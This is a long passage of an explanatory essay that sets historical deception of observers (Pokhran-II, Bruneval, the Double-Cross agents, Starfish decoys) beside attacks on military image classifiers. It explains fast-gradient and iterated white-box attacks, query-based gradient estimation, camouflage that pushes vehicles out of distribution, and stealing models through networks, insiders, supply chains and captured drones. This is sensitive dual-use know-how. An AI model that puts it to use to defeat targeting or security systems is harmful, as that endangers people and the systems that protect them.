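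Details such as the dunes, the plants and the parking places come from later accounts of what was a national triumph for India. They are plausible, and simple enough that any competent engineer might have thought of them, but the public cannot check them against the American pictures. Clark's source for the code names is a 2018 article about the true story behind *Parmanu*, a Hindi spy film about the tests.

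The Chandipur story is weaker. *The Indian Express* reported it four days after the first explosions, and Jeremiah gave it little credence when a journalist asked him about it. Clark writes that American satellites reportedly concentrated on Chandipur and left Pokhran with little or no coverage, which is hard to reconcile with the pictures of Pokhran that American officials later described.

According to AP (1998), CIA director George Tenet told lawmakers that India had deliberately timed its nuclear tests for a season when blowing sand blinds cameras and covers tyre tracks. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives other reasons for the date. In early April the scientists said they needed thirty days. India's president, who knew nothing of the plan, would be abroad until 10 May, and the daughter of a leading scientist was getting married on 27 April. The sand may still have helped, but the preparations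 that Wisner protested about were under way in December, so India does not seem to have been waiting for the storms then.

Indian magazines soon described the Pokhran-II nuclear tests as a case of outwitting satellites. Even so, The Week's *POKHRAN2@20* (1998) conceded that the satellites had been looking, though not closely enough, and that people choose where to point them.

### The picture that nobody read in time

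*India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998) quotes an American official as saying, "Our overhead saw and heard nothing," where "overhead" is jargon for spy satellites. But CBS News soon relayed a *Washington Post* report that a satellite had recorded clear evidence of test preparations at midnight on Sunday, Washington time, six hours before the explosions. The analysts responsible for India's nuclear programme were off duty and saw the pictures only when they came to work on Monday, after the test. In Nuclear Weapon Archive's slightly different version, the one analyst assigned to the site noticed something and was waiting for a review when India announced the tests.

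The timing fits the satellite passes over Pokhran that Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, independently calculated from public orbital data. His table puts a camera satellite over the site from about 9:38 to 9:56 that morning, Indian time, which is just after midnight in Washington. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the engineers had sealed the last shaft at 7:30 and planned to fire at nine, inside a gap of more than five hours between passes. On these figures, the Americans got their incriminating picture only because the test was delayed until 3:45 in the afternoon.

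The unread picture is compatible with the deception story, though some accounts treat the two as rival explanations. AP reported that none of the India analysts was on alert that night because recent pictures had shown nothing unusual at the range. If the engineers' precautions were why those pictures looked normal, they also helped ensure that nobody was waiting for the last one. Indian diplomats' assurances and the volume of material made it more likely that the picture would go unread. Best quotes Jeremiah as saying that "an awful lot of stuff" ended up on the cutting room floor, unseen.

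After the tests, ten analysts spent about five days reviewing the evidence. They could begin to piece together signs that something might have been going on, though similar activity had been visible for years. Jeremiah told a reporter that the episode was about equally an American failure and an Indian success.

### Training images in place of keys

Zhang and colleagues assume a similar shortage of analysts in a future war. People can examine only a small share of what the sensors collect, so classifiers screen it first. A classifier can run overnight and on weekends, but whether it would have raised the alarm over Pokhran depends on the signs it uses, which come from its training images.

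Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average error over *n* labelled pictures as small as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>).

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a picture, *y*<sub>i</sub> its label, *f*<sub>θ</sub> the classifier, and *L* now stands for the loss function. Any feature that tends to accompany a label helps lower this sum. If most military trucks in the pictures are forest green, green becomes useful evidence, much as busy trucks did at Pokhran. The difference is that nobody writes it down as a recognition key.

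The sum also runs only over pictures in the training set. If the set contains no striped trucks, a wrong answer about striped trucks costs nothing during training. The classifier will still give an answer when it meets one. Many classifiers turn their raw scores *z* into shares that add up to one:

*p*<sub>k</sub> = e^(*z*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ e^(*z*<sub>j</sub>).

In an invented example, the raw scores are 2 for "military truck", 1 for "civilian truck" and 0 for "background", which gives military truck 67 per cent. If stripes lower the military truck score to 0.5 and leave the others unchanged, military truck falls to 31 per cent and civilian truck rises to 51. Nothing in the output shows that the picture was unfamiliar.

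The engineers at Pokhran needed to know which signs the interpreters looked for, whereas someone who repaints a truck to fool a classifier needs to know only what its training images lack. A new pattern is probably missing from them. Developers can add artificial patterns to the images in advance, but they can't photograph a pattern that hasn't been invented yet. The painter cannot tell, however, how far the classifier relies on the colours and textures that paint changes. If it relies mainly on the outline and the wheels, repainting the truck may have no effect.

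### Tyres on bombers

In the autumn of 2023, tyres appeared on the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine that long-range drones had attacked repeatedly. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires* (2024) sets out the case that the tyres were meant as a defence against missiles. Around that time, Ukraine had reportedly begun to use a version of its Neptune missile with an infrared camera in the nose. The British-French Storm Shadow has one too. Near the end of their flight, such missiles compare the camera's images with stored pictures.

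The War Zone cites Schuyler Moore's 2024 remark that many computer vision models have trouble with tyres as confirmation from the US military, but the remark is weak support. Her quoted words don't show that she knew why the Russians had used tyres, or that any missile had missed because of them. A seeker that matches stored pictures is also not necessarily a trained classifier, so tyres could defeat one but not the other.

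Moore mainly argued for speed. She wanted ordinary users to be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained on them. "If it takes you six months" to deal with tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. The six months was hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how long retraining actually takes.

At Engels-2 the Russians also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac, which is closer to what Clark describes at Chandipur because they displayed the sign of an aircraft where there was none. Such a sign may not be enough to fool a careful observer. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said of American decoys that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, and asked how one might mimic "pattern of life", the ordinary activity around a real aircraft.

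### Striped trucks

The zebra-striped trucks of June 2026 were travelling among civilian traffic on roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The drones used against them included the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, an operator selects an object that the software may already have flagged, and the drone then makes the final approach by itself.

De Cubber thought that stripes missing from the drone's database would "certainly" affect the detector. Developers cannot simply broaden the software's categories because, as he pointed out, a program trained on military buses should not classify school buses as military. Where military and civilian vehicles share a road, developers have to keep categories narrow to protect civilians, but this also makes an unusual paint job more likely to prevent recognition.

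Humphreys, who described the stripes as pushing a truck "out of distribution", added that a human can easily see through the disguise. That helps the observer only if a human looks. When software searches the video and a person only confirms what it flags, the person may never see a truck that the software misses, especially if one operator is watching several drones. The failure would resemble the one at Pokhran, where the analysts were asleep when the midnight picture arrived. If operators search the video themselves, the stripes probably draw attention to the truck, since no civilian lorry on that road has them.

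A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, replied that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting. He declined to discuss specifics, but said that a human always authorises a strike. His reply shows that Ukraine knew about the paint, but not whether the paint worked. Another truck has since appeared with black-and-white swirls. The zebra pattern may have failed, or somebody may have been trying out variations.

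No public measurement shows how well either the tyres or the stripes worked. A good test of the stripes would compare losses among striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. The two armies may have such figures but have little reason to publish them. The purpose of both measures is also an inference by outsiders.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from radar. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap three-sided pieces of metal that appear as bright spots in radar images, and added them to pictures of military vehicles. They scored a detector from 0 to 100 on how well it found vehicles and named them correctly. It scored 57 without reflectors, 32 with a reflector on each vehicle, and 57 with reflectors scattered at random around the scene. So an unfamiliar object can sharply lower a detector's score without any calculated pattern, provided it sits on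 the vehicle. After the team retrained the detector on such pictures, it scored 56.

They still thought reflectors a poor tactic, because a bright spot on radar usually means something man-made and may prompt the observer to send a camera. A striped truck carries much the same risk. The test was a simulation and used radar reflectors rather than paint, but it does show that a crude change can have a large effect on a detector that has never encountered it.

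### What calculation adds

A crew can paint stripes on a truck in an afternoon. To calculate a pattern that will fool a model, an attacker needs that model or a good substitute, pictures of the truck from the drone's likely angles, an estimate of how large the truck will appear, and a way to reproduce the pattern accurately. The attacker can then measure the pattern's effect, as TNO researchers did when they found a median fall of more than 95 per cent in a detector's accuracy score. An attacker can also design a pattern to produce a particular wrong label. But the measured effect applies only to that model under those conditions, and RAND's Jeep trial showed how quickly it can vanish in the field.

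There is no figure for how well stripes work. The classifier may label the target "civilian truck" or "building", or it may classify it correctly. But less can go wrong with stripes than with the calculated pattern. In the roof-decal study, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, and several cells of the calculated pattern blurred into each pixel. A stripe 30 centimetres wide would still span about five pixels at that resolution. Stripes also don't need exact colours.

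Stripes do not fool people, who recognise a truck by its proportions, wheels, shadow and movement along a road, none of which paint changes. Stripes also attract attention because they look odd. A calculated pattern can avoid attracting attention only while it is a faint digital alteration. If it is large and bold enough to work through a real camera, a person will notice it too. Outdoors, a calculated pattern can still offer a better chance of fooling a known model.

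The engineers at Pokhran did the opposite of the truck painters and made the scene look as familiar as possible. This worked on people, and it would probably have worked as well on a program that compares successive pictures. But it took weeks of nightly labour and a site the engineers could control, neither of which is available for a supply truck on an open road.

In RAND's audio comparison, lowering the sampling rate reduced speaker identification from 82 per cent to 32, while the calculated attack reduced it only to 70. Turning down the volume caused almost as large a drop as the attack, to 75.

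The team had used the calculated attack to make a transcription program turn "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward", although the recording sounded unchanged. They found that the attack could reach a perfect success rate against transcription, with about a minute of computing for each second of sound. It became much less effective only against speaker identification, so the comparison is better evidence of how a calculated attack performs against the wrong program than of how such attacks perform in general. An attacker who doesn't know which program the observer uses faces the same problem.

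Lowering the sampling rate requires no such knowledge. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, the limit is 8,000 hertz, and reducing the rate by a tenth lowers the limit to 7,200. Listeners hardly miss the highest frequencies, but a program trained only on full recordings may well depend on them.

Simple statistics can still detect crude tampering of this sort. When the team plotted the clips by their main statistical features, the quiet, static-filled and slowed recordings formed separate groups, while those with calculated changes were much harder to tell from the originals. An observer with a large stock of normal recordings could flag the crude changes this way. The team also suggests reducing every recording to the same low sampling rate before analysis, so that an enemy gains nothing by lowering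 it.

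## Possessing the observer's equipment: captured devices and white-box attacks

On the night of 27 February 1942, a force of 120 British soldiers parachuted into France near Bruneval, on the Channel coast, to steal part of a Würzburg radar. The Germans used the Würzburg, a dish about three metres across, to direct anti-aircraft guns. Flight Sergeant C.W.H. Cox, an RAF radio mechanic who had never seen one, took it apart in the dark and under fire. The raiders wheeled the pieces to the beach on trolleys and left by sea with a captured German operator. Two raiders died, and six missed the boats and were captured.

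### What the Bruneval parts showed

The British already knew a good deal about the Würzburg. R.V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Staff, described the search for it in a 1947 lecture preserved as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*. One of his staff found a speck on an air photograph, so small that they had to check other pictures to rule out dust. A pilot then flew low past the site and took a clear photograph of the dish. A radio receiver within range could measure the radar's frequency and pulse length.

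A listener hears only the frequency in use at the time, but the captured parts showed that the Germans could tune the set over a wide range, which made it hard to jam.

The reason lies in the receiver, which transmits nothing and so cannot be studied by listening. An introduction to TRE's *Final Technical Report on the German RDF Equipment Captured at Bruneval* singles out the receiver's filter. (TRE was the British radar laboratory, and RDF an early British name for radar.) The designers had matched the width of the filter to the length of the pulse, which brings echoes out of the noise about as well as possible. For pulses of 2 microseconds, the width is roughly

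*B* ≈ 1/τ = 1/0.000002 = 500,000 Hz,

or half a megahertz. A jammer on the right frequency can put all its power into that narrow band. If the operator may retune anywhere within, say, 20 megahertz, the jammer has to cover the whole range, and only a fortieth of its power gets through the filter. Foil strips have no such problem, because they reflect whatever nearby frequency the radar happens to use. So the raid strengthened the case for Window, which the British had already developed.

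Possessing the equipment did not answer every question about it. The introduction warns that some details in the British report are wrong, perhaps because a prisoner gave false or garbled answers.

Listening to an enemy's signals from outside can also mislead. In late 1940 the British tried to jam a radio beam that guided the bombers of a German unit called Kampfgruppe 100. They had the right radio frequency but had mismeasured the tone the beam carried, so the jamming was ineffective until almost the end of the year. According to an editor's note in the CIA text, they found the error only after examining the radio of one of the unit's aircraft, which had crashed in England in late November.

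Wrecks like that one were plentiful during the Blitz because German bombers were coming down in Britain. Once the British went on the attack, the wrecks and prisoners fell into German hands instead. Jones's staff could no longer rely on crashes to supply German equipment, which is partly why the paratroopers had to seize it.

Bomber Command first dropped foil 17 months after the raid, and Jones recalled that it was hard to persuade its commanders that anti-aircraft guns were not their main problem. Boff, in *What did Britain really gain from the daring 1942 Bruneval raid?*, sees little improvement in Bomber Command's casualties as a result of the raid. That is unsurprising for the first 17 months, when the foil was not yet in use.

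The Germans knew what they had lost. They put rings of barbed wire around other Würzburg stations, which made the stations easier to spot from the air.

### The copper block near Rotterdam

A year later the Germans acquired a British radar without a raid. The radar, H2S, used a wavelength of about 10 cm to draw a rough map of the ground for bomber crews. It depended on the cavity magnetron, which generates strong microwaves and whose main part is a solid block of copper. The British had argued for months about whether to risk the magnetron over Germany, because the block would probably survive a crash. On the night of 2 February 1943, on only the second mission with H2S, a Stirling bomber came down near Rotterdam and its magnetron survived.

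German listening stations could not have discovered H2S, because none of their receivers worked at 10 cm. German industry had recently given up research on such short waves as a dead end. From the wreck, the Germans learned the details of the radar and also that the British were using a part of the radio spectrum that Germany had abandoned.

A study group met in Berlin within three weeks, and the Telefunken company began building six replicas. But German engineers lacked a sturdy detector for such high frequencies, and the first receiver, Naxos, did not fly on operations until 2 September, seven months after the crash. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) also lists Korfu, a ground receiver that took bearings on bombers using H2S, and Postklystron, a ground jammer. A German night-fighter radar with a magnetron entered service only in April 1945.

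Meanwhile the British had introduced a version of H2S that worked at 3 cm. They wanted a sharper picture, but the change also took the radar outside the band the Germans had built Naxos to detect.

The British had worried that German fighters were finding their bombers with Naxos, a receiver that detected the bombers' H2S ground-mapping radar. In July 1944 a German crew got lost and landed a Ju 88 equipped with Naxos in Britain. The crew said Naxos was of little use. Another receiver, Flensburg, could home on individual bombers by picking up Monica, a radar the British had fitted to warn of attacks from behind. The RAF removed Monica and kept H2S. The British already knew that their radars gave off signals, but they learned which one put the bombers at greater risk only after they had the aircraft and its crew.

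### A manual for $3,000

William Kampiles worked for some months in 1977 as a junior watch officer at the CIA's operations centre. When he resigned, he stole a copy of the technical manual for the KH-11, a reconnaissance satellite first launched in December 1976. In early 1978 he sold the manual to a Soviet intelligence officer in Athens for $3,000. An American court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

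Soviet trackers could calculate when the KH-11 would pass over, just as the Americans at Area 51 could with Soviet satellites, but they could not tell whether it carried a camera. Earlier American photographic satellites had dropped their film to Earth in capsules, while the KH-11 sent its pictures down electronically. Many later accounts hold that the Soviets did not recognise it as a photographic satellite and therefore left equipment uncovered when it passed. Those accounts are hard to check because they come mainly from the American side, but the mistake would have been natural, since the KH-11 never dropped any capsules.

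According to testimony at the trial, the manual described the system's capabilities and limits, including how it took photographs and how good they were. A reader could use that to work out which satellite passes to hide from and how much detail to disguise. The loss was harder to notice than the Germans' loss of their radar at Bruneval, because the satellite kept flying and the CIA still had other copies of the manual. The agency learned of the sale only after Kampiles told a former colleague about his dealings with the Soviets.

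### What an attacker does with a full copy

A stolen classifier is more useful to an attacker than a manual because the attacker can run it. The attacker can show it a picture of a painted truck, read the scores, change the paint in the picture and try again, without alerting anyone. An attacker who also has the parameters can calculate which changes to make.

A white-box attacker changes the picture to raise the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to lower it. The gradient, written ∇*L*, lists for each pixel how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. An outsider would have to estimate these numbers one at a time, which takes about 10,000 trials for a picture of 10,000 pixels. With the parameters, a computer can calculate them all in one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary classifications.

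Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, give the fast gradient sign method as an example of a white-box attack. It changes the picture *x* into

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*),

where sign(∇*L*) is +1 for pixels that should become brighter and −1 for pixels that should become darker. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε. It may seem wasteful to ignore how large each number in the gradient is. But for small changes δ<sub>i</sub> the loss rises by about

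Σ *g*<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>,

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gradient at pixel *i*. If no pixel may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when each one moves the full distance in its own harmful direction. The total is then ε Σ |*g*<sub>i</sub>|.

A very simple classifier shows how much this can achieve. It takes a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, multiplies each of the 10,000 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive score means "truck". Now the attacker moves every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the score:

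10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.

A change of 0.03 is 3 per cent of the brightness range, about the same limit as in the TNO experiment on video of vehicles. Nobody would notice it in a single pixel, but the score falls from +1.5 to −1.5. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, its confidence in "truck" drops from 82 per cent to 18 per cent.

Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because the ups and downs largely cancel. The typical shift is

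√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03,

a hundred times smaller. That factor of a hundred comes entirely from knowing the signs of the weights. Partial knowledge helps in proportion: an attacker who has 75 per cent of the signs right moves the score by 1.5, since the wrong quarter cancels another quarter. With 55 per cent right, the shift is only 0.3.

The same arithmetic explains why calculated patches are so conspicuous. A patch that covers 4 per cent of the picture can change only 400 of its 10,000 pixels. To shift the score by 2, it must change each of them by 0.5 on average, which is half the full brightness range.

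Real networks are not simple sums. The gradient describes the slope only at the starting point, and a long step can overshoot. Suppose that the loss rises until a pixel has moved by 0.01 and then falls away equally fast. A single step of 0.03 passes the peak and ends lower than it began. The iterated form of the attack takes smaller steps α and recalculates the gradient each time:

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = clip(*x*<sub>t</sub> + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*<sub>t</sub>))).

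The clip operation pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from the original picture. With steps of 0.005, the pixel in the example reaches the peak after two steps and stays there.

Computing time rarely limits the attacker. To make a pattern for a real vehicle, the attacker averages the gradient over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Using 100 views at each of 1,000 steps requires 100,000 gradients, which take about 17 minutes to calculate at a hundredth of a second each.

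What the pattern achieves in the open is another matter, as RAND's Jeep trial showed.

Claims about the military value of such attacks often omit this step. In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen ran a wargame in which a reconnaissance drone had to find an airfield for F-35 fighters to bomb. Without adversarial examples, the drone detected the airfield in one second and the mission succeeded in six minutes. With them on the airfield, detection took 358 seconds, the attackers lost four aircraft and the mission failed. But Chen simulated the adversarial examples by lowering a detection coefficient from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, without attacking a model. The game may show the value of a successful deception, but it cannot show whether a calculated pattern would succeed.

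### Theft from a network, an insider or a supplier

A trained model is a file, often a fairly small one. A detector with 25 million parameters, stored at four bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes. An intruder with an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second could copy it in about eight seconds.

An intruder with that kind of access may not bother with gradients. Smith and Ingram argue that attacks on the software and hardware around a model are often more practical than mathematical ones. Someone inside the system can slow it down, flood it with false alarms or alter the model's parameters. They cite work in which researchers changed the weights of a face-recognition model so that it failed only on particular people. An enemy who can do that to a military classifier doesn't need to paint objects to deceive it.

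An intruder still has reasons to copy the model and leave the original alone. Smith and Ingram advise developers to protect models with checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that no longer match if anyone alters the file. A checksum detects tampering but not copying, because copying leaves the original unchanged. An intruder may also lose access long before the battle but can continue to study a copy.

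Isolating the network makes theft from outside much harder but does little against an insider. Kampiles was a junior employee who had not served long, and he had to carry a paper manual out of the building, whereas a model fits on a memory card. Developers, testers, contractors and the technicians who load software onto drones may all need to handle the model, which gives a recruiter more people to approach.

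A less direct route is through suppliers, because developers rarely write all their own software or train every model from scratch. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building classifiers, and the standard installer gave priority to the public index. The false package collected and sent out user names, network addresses and files from the developer's home directory. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository of trained models. Loading such a file could run the attacker's code. Malicious models were still turning up there a year later.

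Smith and Ingram report no theft of a military model by these means. Military developers may also work on machines without an internet connection, where a malicious package could still do damage but would have trouble sending data to the attacker. But the cases show that an attacker can reach a developer's files without knowing in advance who the developer is.

### A crashed drone

A drone that recognises objects by itself has to carry its model on board, usually on a small computer such as Nvidia's Jetson. If the drone comes down more or less intact, the side under attack is well placed to collect the computer, as the British were to collect equipment from German aircraft during the Blitz.

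In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published the components of the V2U, a Russian strike drone that it said could search for and select targets autonomously. The onboard computer used a Jetson Orin processor. The list implies that the Ukrainians had recovered at least much of one drone. They did not announce that they had extracted its model, but if they had, they would have had good reason to keep it secret. Ukraine risks losing software in the same way with the Hornet drones it sent against Russian trucks, since they make the final approach without an operator and must carry some of their software on board.

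How hard it is to recover a model from a crashed drone depends mostly on how the model is protected. If the storage is unencrypted, copying the file may be nearly enough. If it is encrypted, someone with the hardware can try to capture the model while it is running. Smith and Ingram describe the Hermes attack, in which researchers with physical access to a computer recovered entire models from unencrypted traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor. The original study's title claims "lossless" accuracy, meaning that the stolen copy performed as well as the original. That result doesn't transfer neatly to a Jetson, which has both processors on one chip and so no such external connection to tap. Other researchers have extracted information about models from side channels, the indirect traces that a computation leaves in shared memory or timing. Such attacks need skill and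 a working machine, and a crashed drone may not have one.

The copy from a drone will also differ somewhat from the model that the developers trained. To save power, they often round the parameters from 32 bits to 8 and remove some of them. In the simple classifier above, rounding would barely help the defender, because a weight of 0.01 keeps its sign, and the attacker uses only the sign. Rounding the intermediate results inside a network hinders the attacker more, because it turns smooth functions into step functions, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker then has to build a smooth approximation first.

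Encryption makes the model harder to extract from a captured drone, but the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so the key must be on board or arrive before launch. Developers can keep the key in a protected chip or load it into memory that is wiped when the power fails. They can also program the drone to erase itself. A radio command to erase will not reach the drone if the enemy is jamming its link, and an automatic erase may fail if the drone is already damaged.

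Large numbers make small failure rates matter. If the protection fails in one downed drone out of a hundred, and the enemy collects 300 drones carrying the same model, the chance that at least one yields a readable copy is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This assumes independent failures. If the weakness lies in the design, the enemy needs only enough drones to find it once.

The British faced much the same choice with the magnetron. For part of 1942 they planned to reserve deliveries for aircraft hunting submarines, because a radar set lost at sea was unlikely to reach the Germans, but Bomber Command objected and got its share. A modern army could likewise keep its best classifier on a guarded server and have drones send it video. This requires a working radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for putting the classifier on the drone.

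### A radar and a program

In the CIA text, Jones calls the technical expert a source who "spies on the laws of nature", which are the same on both sides of a front. The Würzburg's transmitter and antenna determined its wavelength, and the Germans built more than 4,000 sets. After the British started dropping foil, the Germans modified the radar to reduce the foil's effect. The Royal Air Force Historical Society lists two of these modifications, Würzlaus and Nuremberg, but neither could stop a strip of the right length from resonating.

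Captured hardware can still go out of date. The tone of the Kampfgruppe 100 beam was a design choice that could be changed, and the British moved H2S from 10 cm to 3 cm. But changing the wavelength requires manufacturing new equipment for every aircraft or station. The Germans also kept what they had learned about microwaves in general from the H2S set captured near Rotterdam, even after H2S changed.

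A captured model's parameters come from one training run on one set of pictures, and another run can produce quite different numbers that work equally well. The developers can also replace the model file without changing the camera. Until they do, every drone with that version has the same parameters, so a pattern that fools one will fool all of them under the same viewing conditions.

From the captured Würzburg parts, British engineers could work out what foil would look like on the screen, but not whether the operators would still pick out the bombers, which depended on the operators' judgement. A classifier's file also contains the step from signal to judgement, so a deceiver who has the file can work out the judgement too, and only what people will do with that judgement remains unknown.

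Jones thought that anyone who understood the technical principles of a piece of enemy equipment could work out the enemy's tactics from them. A classifier's parameters reveal much less. An engineer can look at the Würzburg's filter and say what it is for, but cannot tell from 25 million parameters why the classifier identifies a certain shape as a truck. An attacker can use the parameters to calculate a pattern that works without knowing why it does.

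Some of what a stolen model reveals may also apply to later versions. Its list of categories shows what the observer is looking for and whether the developers have thought of decoys. The model may also leak information about its training pictures. As Smith and Ingram explain, models tend to give higher confidence scores to pictures they trained on, so an attacker can present samples and look for unusually high scores. Other researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. Results for trucks photographed from the air are unlikely to be as clear, but even a rough idea of what the training set lacks would be useful, because the next version will probably be trained on most of the same pictures.

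## Learning from the observer's reactions: wartime feedback and query attacks

A deceiver who has captured nothing can still show the observer something and watch for a reaction. Reactions are usually hard to interpret, but in the Second World War the British could read many of the messages in which German intelligence officers reported what they had learned. The British also controlled the spies who supplied that information.

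### Decrypts and double agents

MI5, the British security service, caught German agents and had some of them keep reporting by radio or in secret ink, with texts that British officers had approved. *OSS Double Agent Operations* (2014), an article in a CIA journal, describes how MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6 used Ultra, the decrypts of German messages, to help identify German agents. Once the captured agents were sending false reports, Ultra provided what the Eisenhower Foundation (2025) calls "constant feedback" on how far the Germans believed their spies.

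From January 1941 the Twenty Committee decided what Britain's double agents could send to Germany. Its chairman, J.C. Masterman, wrote a secret report on the work in 1945, later published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972). According to Masterman, secret sources showed the British that the agents' reports reached Berlin and that the Germans believed them.

The Germans' questions to their agents were another source. In 1941 and 1942 they asked about some 288 airfields, RAF stations and bombing ranges, and about 354 factories and firms. A question also reveals what the asker already knows. In February 1941 the Germans asked one agent whether Vickers had a factory west of the airfield at Hawarden. In June they told another agent exactly where the factory stood and asked where the underground one was.

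Changes in the questions could point to a change of plan. In the autumn of 1940 the Germans asked for the locations of food depots, which an invading army might use or destroy. By the spring of 1941 they were asking about rations and prices instead, and in August MI5's analysts told the army that Germany seemed to have given up invasion for that year. That autumn the Germans asked both kinds of question again. The questions alone did not show whether Germany was planning a new invasion or a tighter blockade, but the analysts correctly judged that it was a blockade.

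The British were also slow to trust what they were seeing. They assumed that Germany had other spies in the country who could check the controlled agents' reports. There were none, and Masterman thought this caution had wasted opportunities.

Some trials produced no usable feedback. In March 1941 the committee had a dummy ammunition dump ready, and an agent reported it to the Germans in the hope that they would bomb it. No bombers came, and the British took the dump down without learning why. In another plan that year, an agent used the Spanish embassy to pass on false documents that made British airfields look badly defended, in order to draw bombers away from towns. The British couldn't gauge the effect until 1945, when they captured German Air Ministry files and found that the Germans had accepted the documents and concluded that airfields were the best targets.

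### Correcting the flying-bomb reports

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London and asked its agents where the bombs were landing. Most were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. The British decided to have the agents exaggerate the number that fell north and west of London and, where possible, keep quiet about those in the south and east. The Germans would then think they were overshooting and shorten the range further, so that more bombs fell before they reached the crowded centre.

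The agents couldn't lie about everything. If a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, the Germans would soon hear of it from someone else. The agents also had to compete with an informant on the Iberian peninsula whom the British called Ostro and did not control. He was sending the Germans reports from fictitious agents in England. His information was almost entirely false, but the Germans believed it.

So the British plotted Ostro's reports on a map, worked out their average position, and adjusted their own agents' reports to compensate. Masterman does not give the calculation, but it must have resembled a weighted average. If Ostro sends *n*<sub>O</sub> reports with an average position *m*<sub>O</sub>, and the controlled agents send *n*<sub>A</sub> reports, then to bring the overall average to *M* the agents' own average has to be

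*m*<sub>A</sub> = *M* + (*n*<sub>O</sub>/*n*<sub>A</sub>)(*M* − *m*<sub>O</sub>).

Suppose the British want the Germans to believe that the bombs land 2 miles too far on average, while 20 reports from Ostro put them 1 mile short. If the agents send 40 reports, they must claim an average of 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 miles too far. Without feedback on Ostro, they would have claimed 2 miles, and the Germans would have calculated an average of only 1 mile too far.

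The V-2 rockets, which followed in September, required a different deception because the Germans could calculate when each rocket should arrive and so match a reported time to a particular launch. The agents therefore reported real explosions in central London but gave the times of rockets that had landed five to eight miles short. Between 20 January and 17 February 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week, until it lay well outside the London region.

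That movement is weaker evidence than it looks. A scientist who knew nothing of the deception studied where the rockets had fallen and attributed the shift to German miscalculation. A captured German map is better evidence. It used the agents' reports for one fortnight and put the average impact near Charing Cross, in central London. The British could measure every crater, but they needed German records to be confident of the cause.

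### Bombs on decoy fires

Most deceivers can judge whether a decoy worked only by the craters around it. During the bombing of British towns, crews at sites called Starfish lit large fires in open country so that bombers would mistake them for a burning town and attack them. The fires had to look right from the air. Historic England's *Decoy Control Building* describes the site at Chew Magna, near Bristol, where the crew could control the type of fire, how fast it caught and how long it burned from a remote shelter.

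Keele University's *First study of its kind sheds new light on Britain's 'forgotten' World War Two decoy sites* reports that by the end of the war 237 Starfish sites protected 81 towns, cities, factories and other places. An estimated 968 tons of German bombs fell on the decoys. The historian Colin Dobinson compiled that figure from what he regarded as conservative estimates by Colonel John Turner, whose Air Ministry department ran the decoys. The department had an interest in the result, but it had the best records.

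The 968 tons of bombs averaged about four tons for each of the 237 sites over the whole war, which was too little feedback to show whether a slow fire worked better than a fast one. In 1992, archaeologists surveying the Mendip Hills also found no surviving craters at Black Down, the first Starfish site, despite claims that it had drawn bombs.

A crater near a decoy could also have come from a bomber that missed its target, as bombers often did. Suppose that 10 of every 100 bombs in a raid land on the decoy field when the fire is burning, and 4 of every 100 when it is dark. The fire then accounts for 6 of the 10. To learn the rate for unlit decoys, the British would have had to leave some decoys unlit at random during raids, which would probably have been hard to justify to people in the nearby towns.

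Still, when a decoy fire failed, the deceiver lost little beyond the fuel and the town's protection that night. An RAF monograph contrasts such protective decoys, which can still work after the enemy recognises one of them, with displays meant to mislead him about where forces are. If he suspects one part of such a display, the whole scheme is in danger, so the deceiver cannot experiment freely. In 1944 the British feared an even worse result, that the Germans would stop believing one of Britain's double agents and take his messages to mean the opposite, which would have pointed them to Normandy.

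### What a model's answers give away

Someone who can query a classifier has none of these problems. Each answer comes back in about a second, and a failed attempt usually has almost no consequences.

The most informative models return a score for every category. An attacker can then estimate the gradient, the list of slopes that a white-box attacker calculates directly from the parameters. For each value *x*<sub>i</sub> in the picture, the attacker submits one copy with that value slightly higher and one with it slightly lower, and compares the loss:

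slope<sub>i</sub> ≈ [*L*(*x*<sub>i</sub> + *h*) − *L*(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *h*)] / 2*h*.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At two queries per value, the attacker needs 6,144 queries to calculate a single step, and an attack takes many steps. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, one step takes 301,056 queries.

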